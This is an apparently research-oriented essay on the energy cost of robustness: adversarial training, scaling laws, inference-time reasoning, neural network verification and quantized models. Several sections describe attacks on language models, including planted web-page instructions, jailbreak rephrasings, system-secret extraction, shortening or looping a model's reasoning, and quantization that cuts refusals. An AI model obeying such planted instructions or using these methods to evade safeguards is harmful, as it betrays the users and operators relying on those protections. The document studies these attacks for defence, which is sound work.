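This is probably too pessimistic. Debenedetti and colleagues' best model reached 60.1%, when the published record was already 71%, and they could not reproduce an earlier result of 63.6% even with the same recipe. They used at most a million synthetic images, and a model gains little from more computation once it has run out of new examples. They note that additional training data made computation considerably more useful.

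Bartoldson and colleagues generated hundreds of millions of synthetic images and took their quality into account. For perfect images, they fitted the loss under attack as

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Doubling both quadruples the computation and reduces the first two terms by about 15%. The 0.48 remains however large the model becomes, and by their conversion from loss to accuracy it corresponds to a ceiling of 90%. With the best images they actually had, the constant is about 0.56 and the ceiling about 84%.

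Their largest model, which classifies thumbnail-sized pictures, reached 73.71% and took more than 10^21 operations to train. At 1.6 trillion operations per joule, the peak 16-bit figure for a Rubin chip, training would use at least 170 kilowatt-hours. They estimate that reaching human performance would take around 10^30 operations, or roughly 170 terawatt-hours at the same efficiency. A one-gigawatt power station would take around twenty years to produce that much.

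Part of the remaining gap comes from invalid images in the test. Three members of the research group and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong. From their answers, the group classed 727 as invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. The group puts human accuracy on the whole test at about 90%, which matches the ceiling. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.5%. Three people are a small sample, but training a model to recognise objects that people can no longer see would waste energy.

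The study also found considerable waste in earlier work. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation by training smaller models on more images. Another of their models beat that record by about one percentage point with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, which cuts the computation per image by around 70%. Halving a model from the size that minimizes training computation increases that computation by only about 10%. The extra training is therefore worthwhile for a model that will be heavily used, since the smaller model saves energy on every image.

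Results on larger photographs are more encouraging. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wang and colleagues' AdvXL project scaled adversarial training up to a billion parameters and about five billion examples. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, the resulting model correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered images and 71% of images attacked at ε = 4/255, the latter more than ten points above earlier work. The project increased data and model size together, so its results don't show how much robustness either increase adds for the energy it uses.

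More recent methods aim for robustness without the attack steps. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports robustness from a different way of learning, in experiments that fit on a single graphics chip. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) proposes running a chip at reduced voltage, so that the resulting errors make attacks less effective. If this works, lowering the voltage would both save energy and add robustness. But defences based on random errors have often failed. Many attacks follow the model's gradients, and noise can hide the gradients without removing the model's mistakes, so a defence may fail when an attacker averages over many runs or uses another method.

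### A theorem about model size

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), suggests that robustness may need a much larger model, which would use more energy on every request. The theorem concerns smoothness, measured by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. When the constant is small, it is hard to change the model's answer with small alterations to the input.

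Suppose there are n training examples, each made of d numbers, and a model with p parameters. The labels contain some random noise, and the model fits them more closely than would be possible without memorising part of that noise. Let η be the amount by which its training error falls below the noise level. Then, with high probability and leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \eta \sqrt{\frac{n d}{p}}$$

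A model needs about n parameters to fit n labels. It needs about n × d parameters, where d is the input dimension, to fit them smoothly enough that its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

The proof first estimates how likely a single smooth function is to fit the noisy labels. The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions which implies that a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that the function departs from that value to match one noisy label is therefore tiny, around exp(−d/Lip²), and the chance that it does so for n labels is around exp(−nd/Lip²). A model with p adjustable parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions. For one of them to match all n labels, p has to be at least about nd/Lip², which rearranges to the formula above.

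For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, n × d is about 154 million. The most robust networks have between 79 and 366 million parameters. Their closeness to n × d is mostly a coincidence, because those networks trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, and because real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

The theorem also doesn't show that a large model will be robust. It gives a minimum size for a particular kind of smooth fit, but ordinary training can still produce a huge model that is easy to fool. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that doesn't memorise noise. A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a model is fragile in practice either, since the output might change sharply only in regions where no real input lies.

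How parameter count affects energy use is also uncertain. The theorem concerns the total number of parameters and sets no minimum on how many must be active. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, activates only about 3% of its parameters for each token.

Mathematicians have been relaxing the assumptions behind the law of robustness. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) lists isoperimetry, limited parameter size and label noise among the original conditions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the limit on parameter size for simple networks, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers a broad family of input distributions that includes the bell curve. Even with weaker assumptions, the law is still about a model's size and smoothness.

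### Reasoning for longer at run time

A language model can also use more computation after training, by reasoning for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this makes attacks less likely to succeed. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's early reasoning models, without adversarially training them against the attacks.

In the simplest experiments, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the passage with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a second language model, which made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.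 The same happened when the model read web pages with planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED".

OpenAI also asked forty people to attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. At the three levels in between, they needed 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, with no steady rise. When the testers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Most of that drop came from the first increases in reasoning, since the rates at the top three levels were nearly the same.

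Longer reasoning helps a model apply clear rules, but the benefit mostly disappeared when the rules were unclear. Attackers rephrased forbidden requests as innocent ones, for instance by asking how people had plagiarised academic work in the past. People disagree about whether a general answer to that breaks a rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the weak protection to loopholes in the rules and a mismatch with the automatic grader.

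Extra reasoning can also be unproductive. Within a given setting, attacks usually succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had become stuck in a loop. An attacker can sometimes get a model to reason less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor could look for unusually short reasoning to detect such attacks.

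Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of reasoning by appending "Wait" when a model stopped too early and making it answer when it reached the limit. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from 35% to 75%. Its success rate at protecting a secret contained in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed.

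Wu and colleagues then assumed that the attacker can read the reasoning, as is possible with many open models. The result reversed. For planted instructions, one model's robustness fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. They explain this with a simple calculation: if every token has at least a small chance q of revealing something forbidden, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

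$$1 - (1 - q)^L$$

With q at one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one failure is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. But the test counts a failure when forbidden material appears in the reasoning, even if the final answer is safe. Such a failure is serious when the material is a secret password, but matters less when it is a planted instruction, because the attacker usually wants to control the model's final action.

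Hiding the reasoning removes only some of the danger. A model that uses tools may act on a planted instruction halfway through its reasoning, before it has had time to reject the instruction. Attackers can also get some models to repeat hidden reasoning in their answers.

If each token takes about 1 joule, roughly what Luo and colleagues measured on a busy server, the 16,000 tokens behind QwQ-32B's 40-point gain take 4.4 Wh, about thirteen times the energy of a short chatbot answer. If a service with a billion messages a day extended its reasoning this much on all of them, it would use about 4 gigawatt-hours more each day, similar to the peak-speed estimate for training a leading model once.

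Longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so not all of the energy it uses should be attributed to robustness. The operator can also choose when to use it, for example when an agent reads an untrusted web page or is about to send money. Adversarial training and larger models don't offer this choice. Randomized smoothing, a defence for image classifiers that combines the answers to many noisy copies of an input, can also use extra computation selectively.

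### Inputs that waste energy

Some attackers use inputs called sponge examples to try to increase a model's energy use rather than change its answer. These inputs often work by defeating an energy-saving feature. For instance, some hardware skips multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network takes more energy to process.

An attacker who can tamper with training data may not need special inputs to raise a model's energy use. In one experiment in *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a poisoned model used more energy on ordinary images and still classified 94% of them correctly, so someone who tested only accuracy could miss the attack. Attackers can also try to limit the extra energy use to images with a hidden trigger, but the models in these experiments sometimes used more energy on ordinary images too.

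An obvious way to make a reasoning model waste energy is to lengthen its reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues use the term "nerd sniping" for trapping a model in long, unproductive thought, and they found that some automated attacks did this by accident. Operators can cap the wasted energy by limiting the number of tokens. But a low limit also cuts off the reasoning that helps the model recognise planted instructions, so operators have to decide how much waste to tolerate.

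### Measuring the exchange rate

No study covered here estimates how much energy robustness requires when a large language model is in use. Zaremba and colleagues plot attack success against reasoning computation but don't report energy use. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate electricity use, but only for training image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* counts training operations but leaves out failed preliminary runs and the attacks used for testing, which can require a lot of computation.

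A useful measure would add up all of these and spread the one-off part over the model's working life. For a robust model (r) and an ordinary one (0), the extra energy per request for each percentage point of robustness is

$$\frac{(T_r - T_0)/R + (e_r - e_0)}{S_0 - S_r}$$

where T is the energy for training and testing, R the number of requests the model will answer, e the energy per request, and S the attack success rate in percentage points. The digit classifier's 12 Wh of extra training, spread over a million digits, comes to about 0.2 millionths of a watt-hour per point. The estimate for QwQ-32B is about 0.1 Wh per point. These differ by a factor of about 500,000, but one model reads single digits and the other reads documents, so the comparison says almost nothing about which method is more efficient.

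A fair comparison would have to test the methods on the same task. Researchers could prepare several versions of one open language model that browses the web: some with increasing amounts of adversarial training, some with more parameters, and some with longer reasoning. All versions would need to perform equally well on ordinary pages, because the energy figures alone would not show a loss of quality. The same attackers, with a fixed budget, would then plant instructions in the pages and could adapt their attacks to each version, while a meter at the wall recorded the whole server's energy use. The test would also have to include attacks that the developers had not trained against. If adversarial training still worked against those, it would add very little energy per request for a popular service, because the training energy would be spread over many requests. If it failed and only longer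 reasoning worked, robustness would require extra energy for every request.

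## How the cost of a certificate grows with the model

The energy needed to certify a model depends on the method. Exact methods search through the ways a network can behave, and in the worst case each additional unit doubles the search. Statistical methods run the model thousands of times, so their energy use grows only in proportion to the model's, but they give a weaker guarantee. Exact methods work well for small networks that control machines and for some image classifiers, but they are far from working for large language models.

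### Why exact proofs can take so long

Most of the networks that people try to certify consist largely of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Such a unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. A verifier is a program that searches for a certificate or a counterexample. If every unit's state is known, the network reduces to a single linear formula, and finding the worst output is easy. The difficulty comes from unstable units, which some permitted inputs switch on and others switch off. With k unstable units, there are up to 2^k combinations to consider, which is 1,024 for 10 units and about 10^90 for 300.

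Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is hard because a ReLU network can represent 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. One such clause might be "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds. A few more units per variable can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

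But many puzzles are much easier than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the competing verifiers solved all 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses.

### Bounds on a small network

Verifiers skip most of the combinations by calculating bounds on the output. Here is a network with one input and two ReLU units:

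$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x) \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x + 1) \qquad y = 1.2 + h_1 - h_2$$

Suppose a positive y means "stop sign", the original input is x = 0, and an attacker can move x anywhere between −2 and 2. The lowest value y can take is 0.2, so the attacker can't change the answer, and the verifier has to prove this.

Interval bound propagation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 3, so y is at least 1.2 + 0 − 3 = −1.8. This bound is too loose to prove anything, because it combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 3, which no single x can produce. The method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

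Linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on x. The value of h₂ never rises above the straight line between its two end points, which is ¾(x + 2). The value of h₁ never falls below the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$y \ge 1.2 + \alpha x - \tfrac{3}{4}(x + 2) = -0.3 + (\alpha - 0.75)\,x$$

With α = 0, the lowest value is −1.8, and with α = 1 it is −0.8. The best choice is α = 0.75, which gives −0.3. A method called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes automatically. In this example even the best slope isn't enough, so the verifier turns to branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately:

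1. If the first unit is off, x is between −2 and 0. Then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at least 0.2.
2. If the first unit is on, x is between 0 and 2. The second unit must then be on as well, so y = 1.2 + x − (x + 1) = 0.2.

Both results are positive, which completes the certificate. The verifier looked at two cases instead of four because it never had to split on the second unit. In a large network, settling a case early can save the verifier from checking billions of combinations.

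A verifier can also discard inputs that a bound has already settled, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues do in *Clip-and-Verify*. With α = 0, the bound above is −0.3 − 0.75x, which is positive whenever x is below −0.4. The second unit is on for all the remaining inputs, from −0.4 to 2, so the output there is 0.2 + h₁ − x. This is at least 0.2 because h₁ is never smaller than x, which proves the result without any split. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that the technique can cut the running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

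### What verifiers manage in practice

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the main test of these programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. The organisers ran every verifier on rented machines of equal cost, and each team could choose a machine with a graphics chip or one with more processor cores. The time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

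α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs many cases at once on a GPU. In July 2026, thirteen verifiers competed on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%). Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

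Here are some of α,β-CROWN's results. "Solved" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 100% | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Power-grid models | 4,000–680,000 | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 95.6% | 80.0% |
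| Classifier for 200 kinds of small photographs | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, a classifier for larger photographs | 138 million | 100% | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times the size of the largest vision transformer in the table, yet the winner solved all of the VGG-16 problems and left more than a third of the transformer problems unsolved. Part of the reason is that whoever proposes a benchmark also chooses its disturbances and time limits. The VGG-16 problems had 20 minutes each on average, and some alter only a single pixel, whereas the transformer problems had 100 seconds each and alter every pixel. Transformers also multiply changing quantities together, which makes straight-line bounds less accurate.

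The unsolved shares overstate how hard ordinary images are. For the transformers and for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the proposers had removed images that a simple linear bound could certify. α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the remaining CIFAR-100 images in 2025.

The traffic-sign networks use one-bit weights so that they can run on devices with little energy. Whenever α,β-CROWN solved a problem on these networks, it did so by finding a counterexample. In 2025 it solved 43 of 45 problems this way, including at least seven of the nine with the smallest disturbance, so these particular networks were efficient but very easy to fool.

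Some claimed proofs are wrong. In 2025, the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 problems. Allowing for small rounding differences, the organisers counted 19 of these as incorrect. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. In 2026, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This could be a real advance, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark's proposers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the regular track.

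The organisers did not measure electricity use. If the winner's machine draws about 300 watts, a six-hour benchmark uses at most 1.8 kilowatt-hours. A problem that runs for 100 seconds without an answer uses 8 watt-hours, about as much as 25 short chatbot answers, and leaves the developer with no certificate.

### One proof for everything, or one per input

For a small control network, a single proof can cover every situation of a certain kind. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 units and five inputs. When researchers first verified properties of these networks, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. In 2026, α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in around two seconds each, which takes 0.17 Wh at 300 watts.

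With so few inputs, a verifier can divide the input range itself into small boxes and check each one. Another benchmark, cersyve, requires proofs of safety properties that hold in every state of a controlled system with two to six inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of its problems in 2025. The developer proves such a property once, and the certificate requires no extra energy while the system operates.

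Dividing the input range doesn't work for photographs. Even a tiny CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each number once produces 2^3,072 boxes. A proof for an image classifier therefore usually covers only small changes to one photograph. A developer can certify a fixed set of test images once and use the certified share as an estimate for similar images. Certifying each new image as it arrives instead adds to the energy used by every request.

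### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any network because it only needs to run it. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and takes the answer that the model gives most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that at least a share p_A of all possible noisy copies get the most common answer and at most a share p_B get the next most common. The majority answer then stays the same for every alteration shorter than

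$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. About 97.7% of the curve lies below the point two standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2. The formula works because an attacker who alters the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. After a small shift, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so a large majority for one answer can't disappear. In the worst case, all the remaining copies get the same wrong answer, so p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

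The operator can only test some of the possible copies. If n copies all agree, the true share might still be slightly below 100%. The probability of n agreements is p^n, so at 99.9% confidence the operator can rule out any p for which p^n is below 0.001. This leaves

$$p_A = 0.001^{1/n}$$

as the lowest share that the operator can't rule out. To estimate the energy, take ResNet-50, a common photograph classifier that performs about 8 billion operations per image. At a Rubin chip's peak 16-bit efficiency, that takes 0.005 joules. Tripling it, to correct for the average error that Yang and colleagues found in such estimates, gives 0.015 joules per copy.

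| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lowest plausible share | Largest certified radius | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 0.0004 Wh |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ | 0.004 Wh |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ | 0.04 Wh |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ | 0.4 Wh |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ | 4 Wh |

Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100,000 takes a hundred times as much energy but increases the radius by a factor of only 1.55. At 100,000 copies, certifying one photograph takes slightly more energy than generating a short chatbot answer.

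The improvement is even smaller if the copies don't all agree. When 99% agree, going from 1,000 to 100,000 copies increases the radius from about 2.0σ to 2.3σ, and it can't exceed 2.33σ however many copies are used. Adding more noise also increases the radius and needs no extra energy, but it makes the images harder to recognise, so the model makes more mistakes.

These radii measure the total length of an alteration, not the change to each pixel. With σ at half the brightness range, 100,000 copies certify a length of up to 1.9. An alteration of that length could change each of the 150,528 numbers in a typical photograph by 0.5% of the brightness range, or it could turn a single pixel from black to white.

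At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% reduces the radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ when all 100,000 copies agree.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that many chips can share the sampling. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the energy used. The certificate also applies to the majority vote, not the original model, so the operator has to run the model on many noisy copies of the input for ordinary answers too, though fewer than for a certificate.

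An alternative that needs less computation uses the model's Lipschitz constant, L. Here, L is the most that the top answer's lead over the next can shrink per unit of change to the input. If that lead is m, no change smaller than m/L can alter the answer. Once the developer has calculated L, each certificate needs only one run of the model. Cullen and colleagues note that such methods can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they work with fewer kinds of network and often certify a smaller radius.

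### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network so that verifiers need less work. Interval bounds are often loose because ordinary training gives the network no reason to keep them tight. A method called MTL-IBP therefore adds the bounds to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = (1 - w) \times \text{loss on an attacked image} + w \times \text{worst loss the interval bounds allow}$$

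A larger w makes the network easier to certify but usually less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. In this table, ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel, and certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly, with a proof that no permitted change alters the classification.

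| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

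Ordinary training reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so these networks lose around 10 points for certificates at 2/255 and almost 40 points at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained model classified 73.7% of images correctly under attack at 8/255, about twice the share certified here. Their model was much larger and had far more training data, so the certificates don't account for the whole difference.

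The two networks at 2/255 show most clearly that proofs take more computation on a larger model. Widening the network increased ordinary accuracy by almost two points, but it more than doubled the number of unanswered cases and reduced certified accuracy by almost six points. The wide network may still be more robust, because if every unanswered case turned out to be provable, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. At 8/255, widening barely changed the unanswered share, probably because training had already made the bounds tight.

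The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. At 300 watts, each of these cases would use 83 watt-hours, and all of them about 250 kilowatt-hours. Ladner and colleagues warn that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody has the resources to establish the guarantees.

How a network represents a function also affects how much computation a proof takes. A tool called ReLUSplitter replaces stable units with unstable ones without changing the network's output, which makes the same property harder to prove. This suggests that developers could sometimes reduce the computation without losing accuracy by replacing unstable units with stable ones. Pruning could also help, because deleting an unstable unit removes a possible split, but the developer would have to certify the pruned network.

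### Certified robustness and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not by itself make a model secure. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and even an input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate. If an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign by more than ε so that the model classifies it as a speed limit sign, the operator sees only the altered picture and can't tell its certificate from one for a genuine speed limit sign.

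An extreme example is a classifier that gives the same answer for every image, with 75% agreement among noisy copies. This classifier is useless, but the smoothing formula still certifies a radius of 0.67σ for every image.

Certificates can also help an attacker. An attacker who knows that no alteration within a certain distance will succeed can skip that region and search further out. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that operators who trust a "guarantee" may neglect other defences, even though the usual certificates don't cover rotating or shifting an image.

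The objection is strongest for certificates on live inputs, where nobody knows the right answer. Certified accuracy still has a clear meaning on labelled test images. For 66% of the images in Kaulen's first test, the model's answer is right and no permitted alteration can change it. For live inputs, Cullen and colleagues think a missing certificate is the only reliable and useful signal. An operator could send inputs without one to a person or a larger model, but would first have to spend energy trying to certify every input.

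### What can be certified for language models

Exact verifiers cannot yet handle networks anywhere near the size of a large language model. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while DeepSeek V4 Pro activates more than 600,000 times as many for each token. *ZonoGPT* (2026), from the developers of NeuralSAT, proposes a method for large GPT models, though the "Towards" in its subtitle suggests that the work is preliminary.

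Even with enough computing power, it would be hard to specify what to prove. Text has no natural equivalent of a 1% change in brightness. A verifier could consider a list of permitted substitutions, but a prompt in which 20 words have four synonyms each already has 95 trillion versions. Acceptable outputs are also hard to define, because a chatbot can give many acceptable answers to the same question, while an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmless answer.

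Researchers can certify small components around a language model. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses two classifiers with 128 hidden units each. One recognises users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the resulting numbers, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 2026, the two best verifiers solved all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

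These proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording could fall outside the box. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. Still, a certified classifier could check requests before they reach a larger model, and running the proofs would use energy only once.

Another method, erase-and-check, protects a filter against text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. The filter checks the prompt, then checks it again with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter recognises the original request as harmful, no added ending of up to d tokens can hide it. This takes d + 1 checks, or 21 for endings of up to 20 tokens. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the filter has to try every possible deletion of up to d tokens. For three inserted tokens in a 500-token prompt, that is almost 21 million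 checks. The extra checks also increase the risk that the filter blocks a harmless prompt because some shortened version of it looks harmful.

Smoothing could in principle certify a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a chatbot refuses a request, by randomly deleting words from the request instead of adding noise to pixels. At 0.34 Wh per answer, answering 1,000 altered copies of the request would use 340 Wh, and answering 100,000 would use 34 kWh. Stopping each answer as soon as it is clear whether the model refuses would save most of this energy, but the overhead would still be very large for a service with a billion messages a day.

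### Proofs about ordinary software

AI systems now write proofs about ordinary software, and the cost of such proofs fell sharply in 2026, but this doesn't make certificates for neural networks correspondingly cheaper. Programmers write ordinary software in parts that each have a purpose, such as a loop that stops at the end of a list, and a proof can follow those parts. The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive, and almost everything specific to the model is in its weights. An AI-written proof could establish that this code never reads outside its memory, but it would not show that the network recognises a stop sign.

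AI can still help by writing better verifiers, as Vibecheck's second place suggests. Vibecheck has to search through the same kinds of cases as its competitors, though, and on the regular benchmarks it solved slightly fewer problems than α,β-CROWN. Proofs about the verifiers themselves might be more valuable. Eight of the thirteen verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or an invalid counterexample, and the organisers want every verifier to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would make certificates more trustworthy, but producing and checking them would take some energy.

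## Whether compressed language models keep their safety behaviour

Language models with 8-bit weights usually refuse harmful requests about as often as the 16-bit originals. At 4 bits, some models refuse less, some refuse more and some hardly change. At 2 or 3 bits, many refuse much less. Tests of answer quality detect only some of these changes. Most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is a weak guide to the largest ones.

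### How rounding can change a decision

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Quantization software typically splits the weights into groups of, say, 64, and spaces 16 levels evenly from the smallest weight in a group to the largest. Suppose a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45. The levels are then 0.05 apart, and the software stores only the number of the level nearest to each weight:

| Original weight | Stored level | Weight the model uses | Error |
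|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.12 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.24 | 11 | 0.25 | +0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

The rounding error is at most half a gap, or 0.025. With 8 bits there would be 256 levels, and the error would be at most 0.0015. The software also has to store each group's lowest value and gap, often as two 16-bit numbers, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. One unusually large weight makes its whole group less accurate because it widens the gaps. If the largest weight here were 1.20, the gaps would double.

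These errors are small and partly cancel when the model adds up thousands of products. But a refusal can depend on a narrow margin. Suppose the model scores "I" (as in "I can't help with that") at 2.1 and "Sure" at 2.0 as the first word of its reply. If rounding shifts the difference by 0.2 in favour of "Sure", the reply starts with "Sure" and the model will probably go on to comply. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites evidence that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens, and that 4-bit rounding breaks the refusals that had the narrowest margins before rounding.

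Perplexity, the usual measure of a compressed model's quality, can easily miss such a change. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

and a lower number means better prediction. If one token in 200 becomes ten times less likely, perplexity rises by only 1.2%, even if that token decided whether the model refused.

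Rounding also degrades a model's output much more on some inputs than on others. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, using 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The methods mostly produced large errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors.

Refusal may be vulnerable because it depends on a small part of the network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes moving weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training. The MLP layers, which process each token separately, carried most of the refusal behaviour, especially near the middle of the network. Moving more safety-trained layers sometimes made the model refuse less, so the effect of changing several layers together is hard to predict from the effect of changing each one alone.

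### Versions that write well but refuse less

Kadadekar found the nine compressed models that write well but refuse less by testing 51 combinations of model and number format. The tests covered six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each at its highest available precision and in several compressed versions. Of the 45 compressed versions, 34 use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at roughly 2 to 8 bits. The other 11 use AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to help choose the rounded values.

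Each version went through the same tests. The quality tests compared its answers with reference answers and checked their coherence. The safety tests measured refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing. Kadadekar labelled a version a "hidden danger" if its quality had dropped by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate on harmful requests had fallen by at least 10. These are the nine:

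| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, about 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
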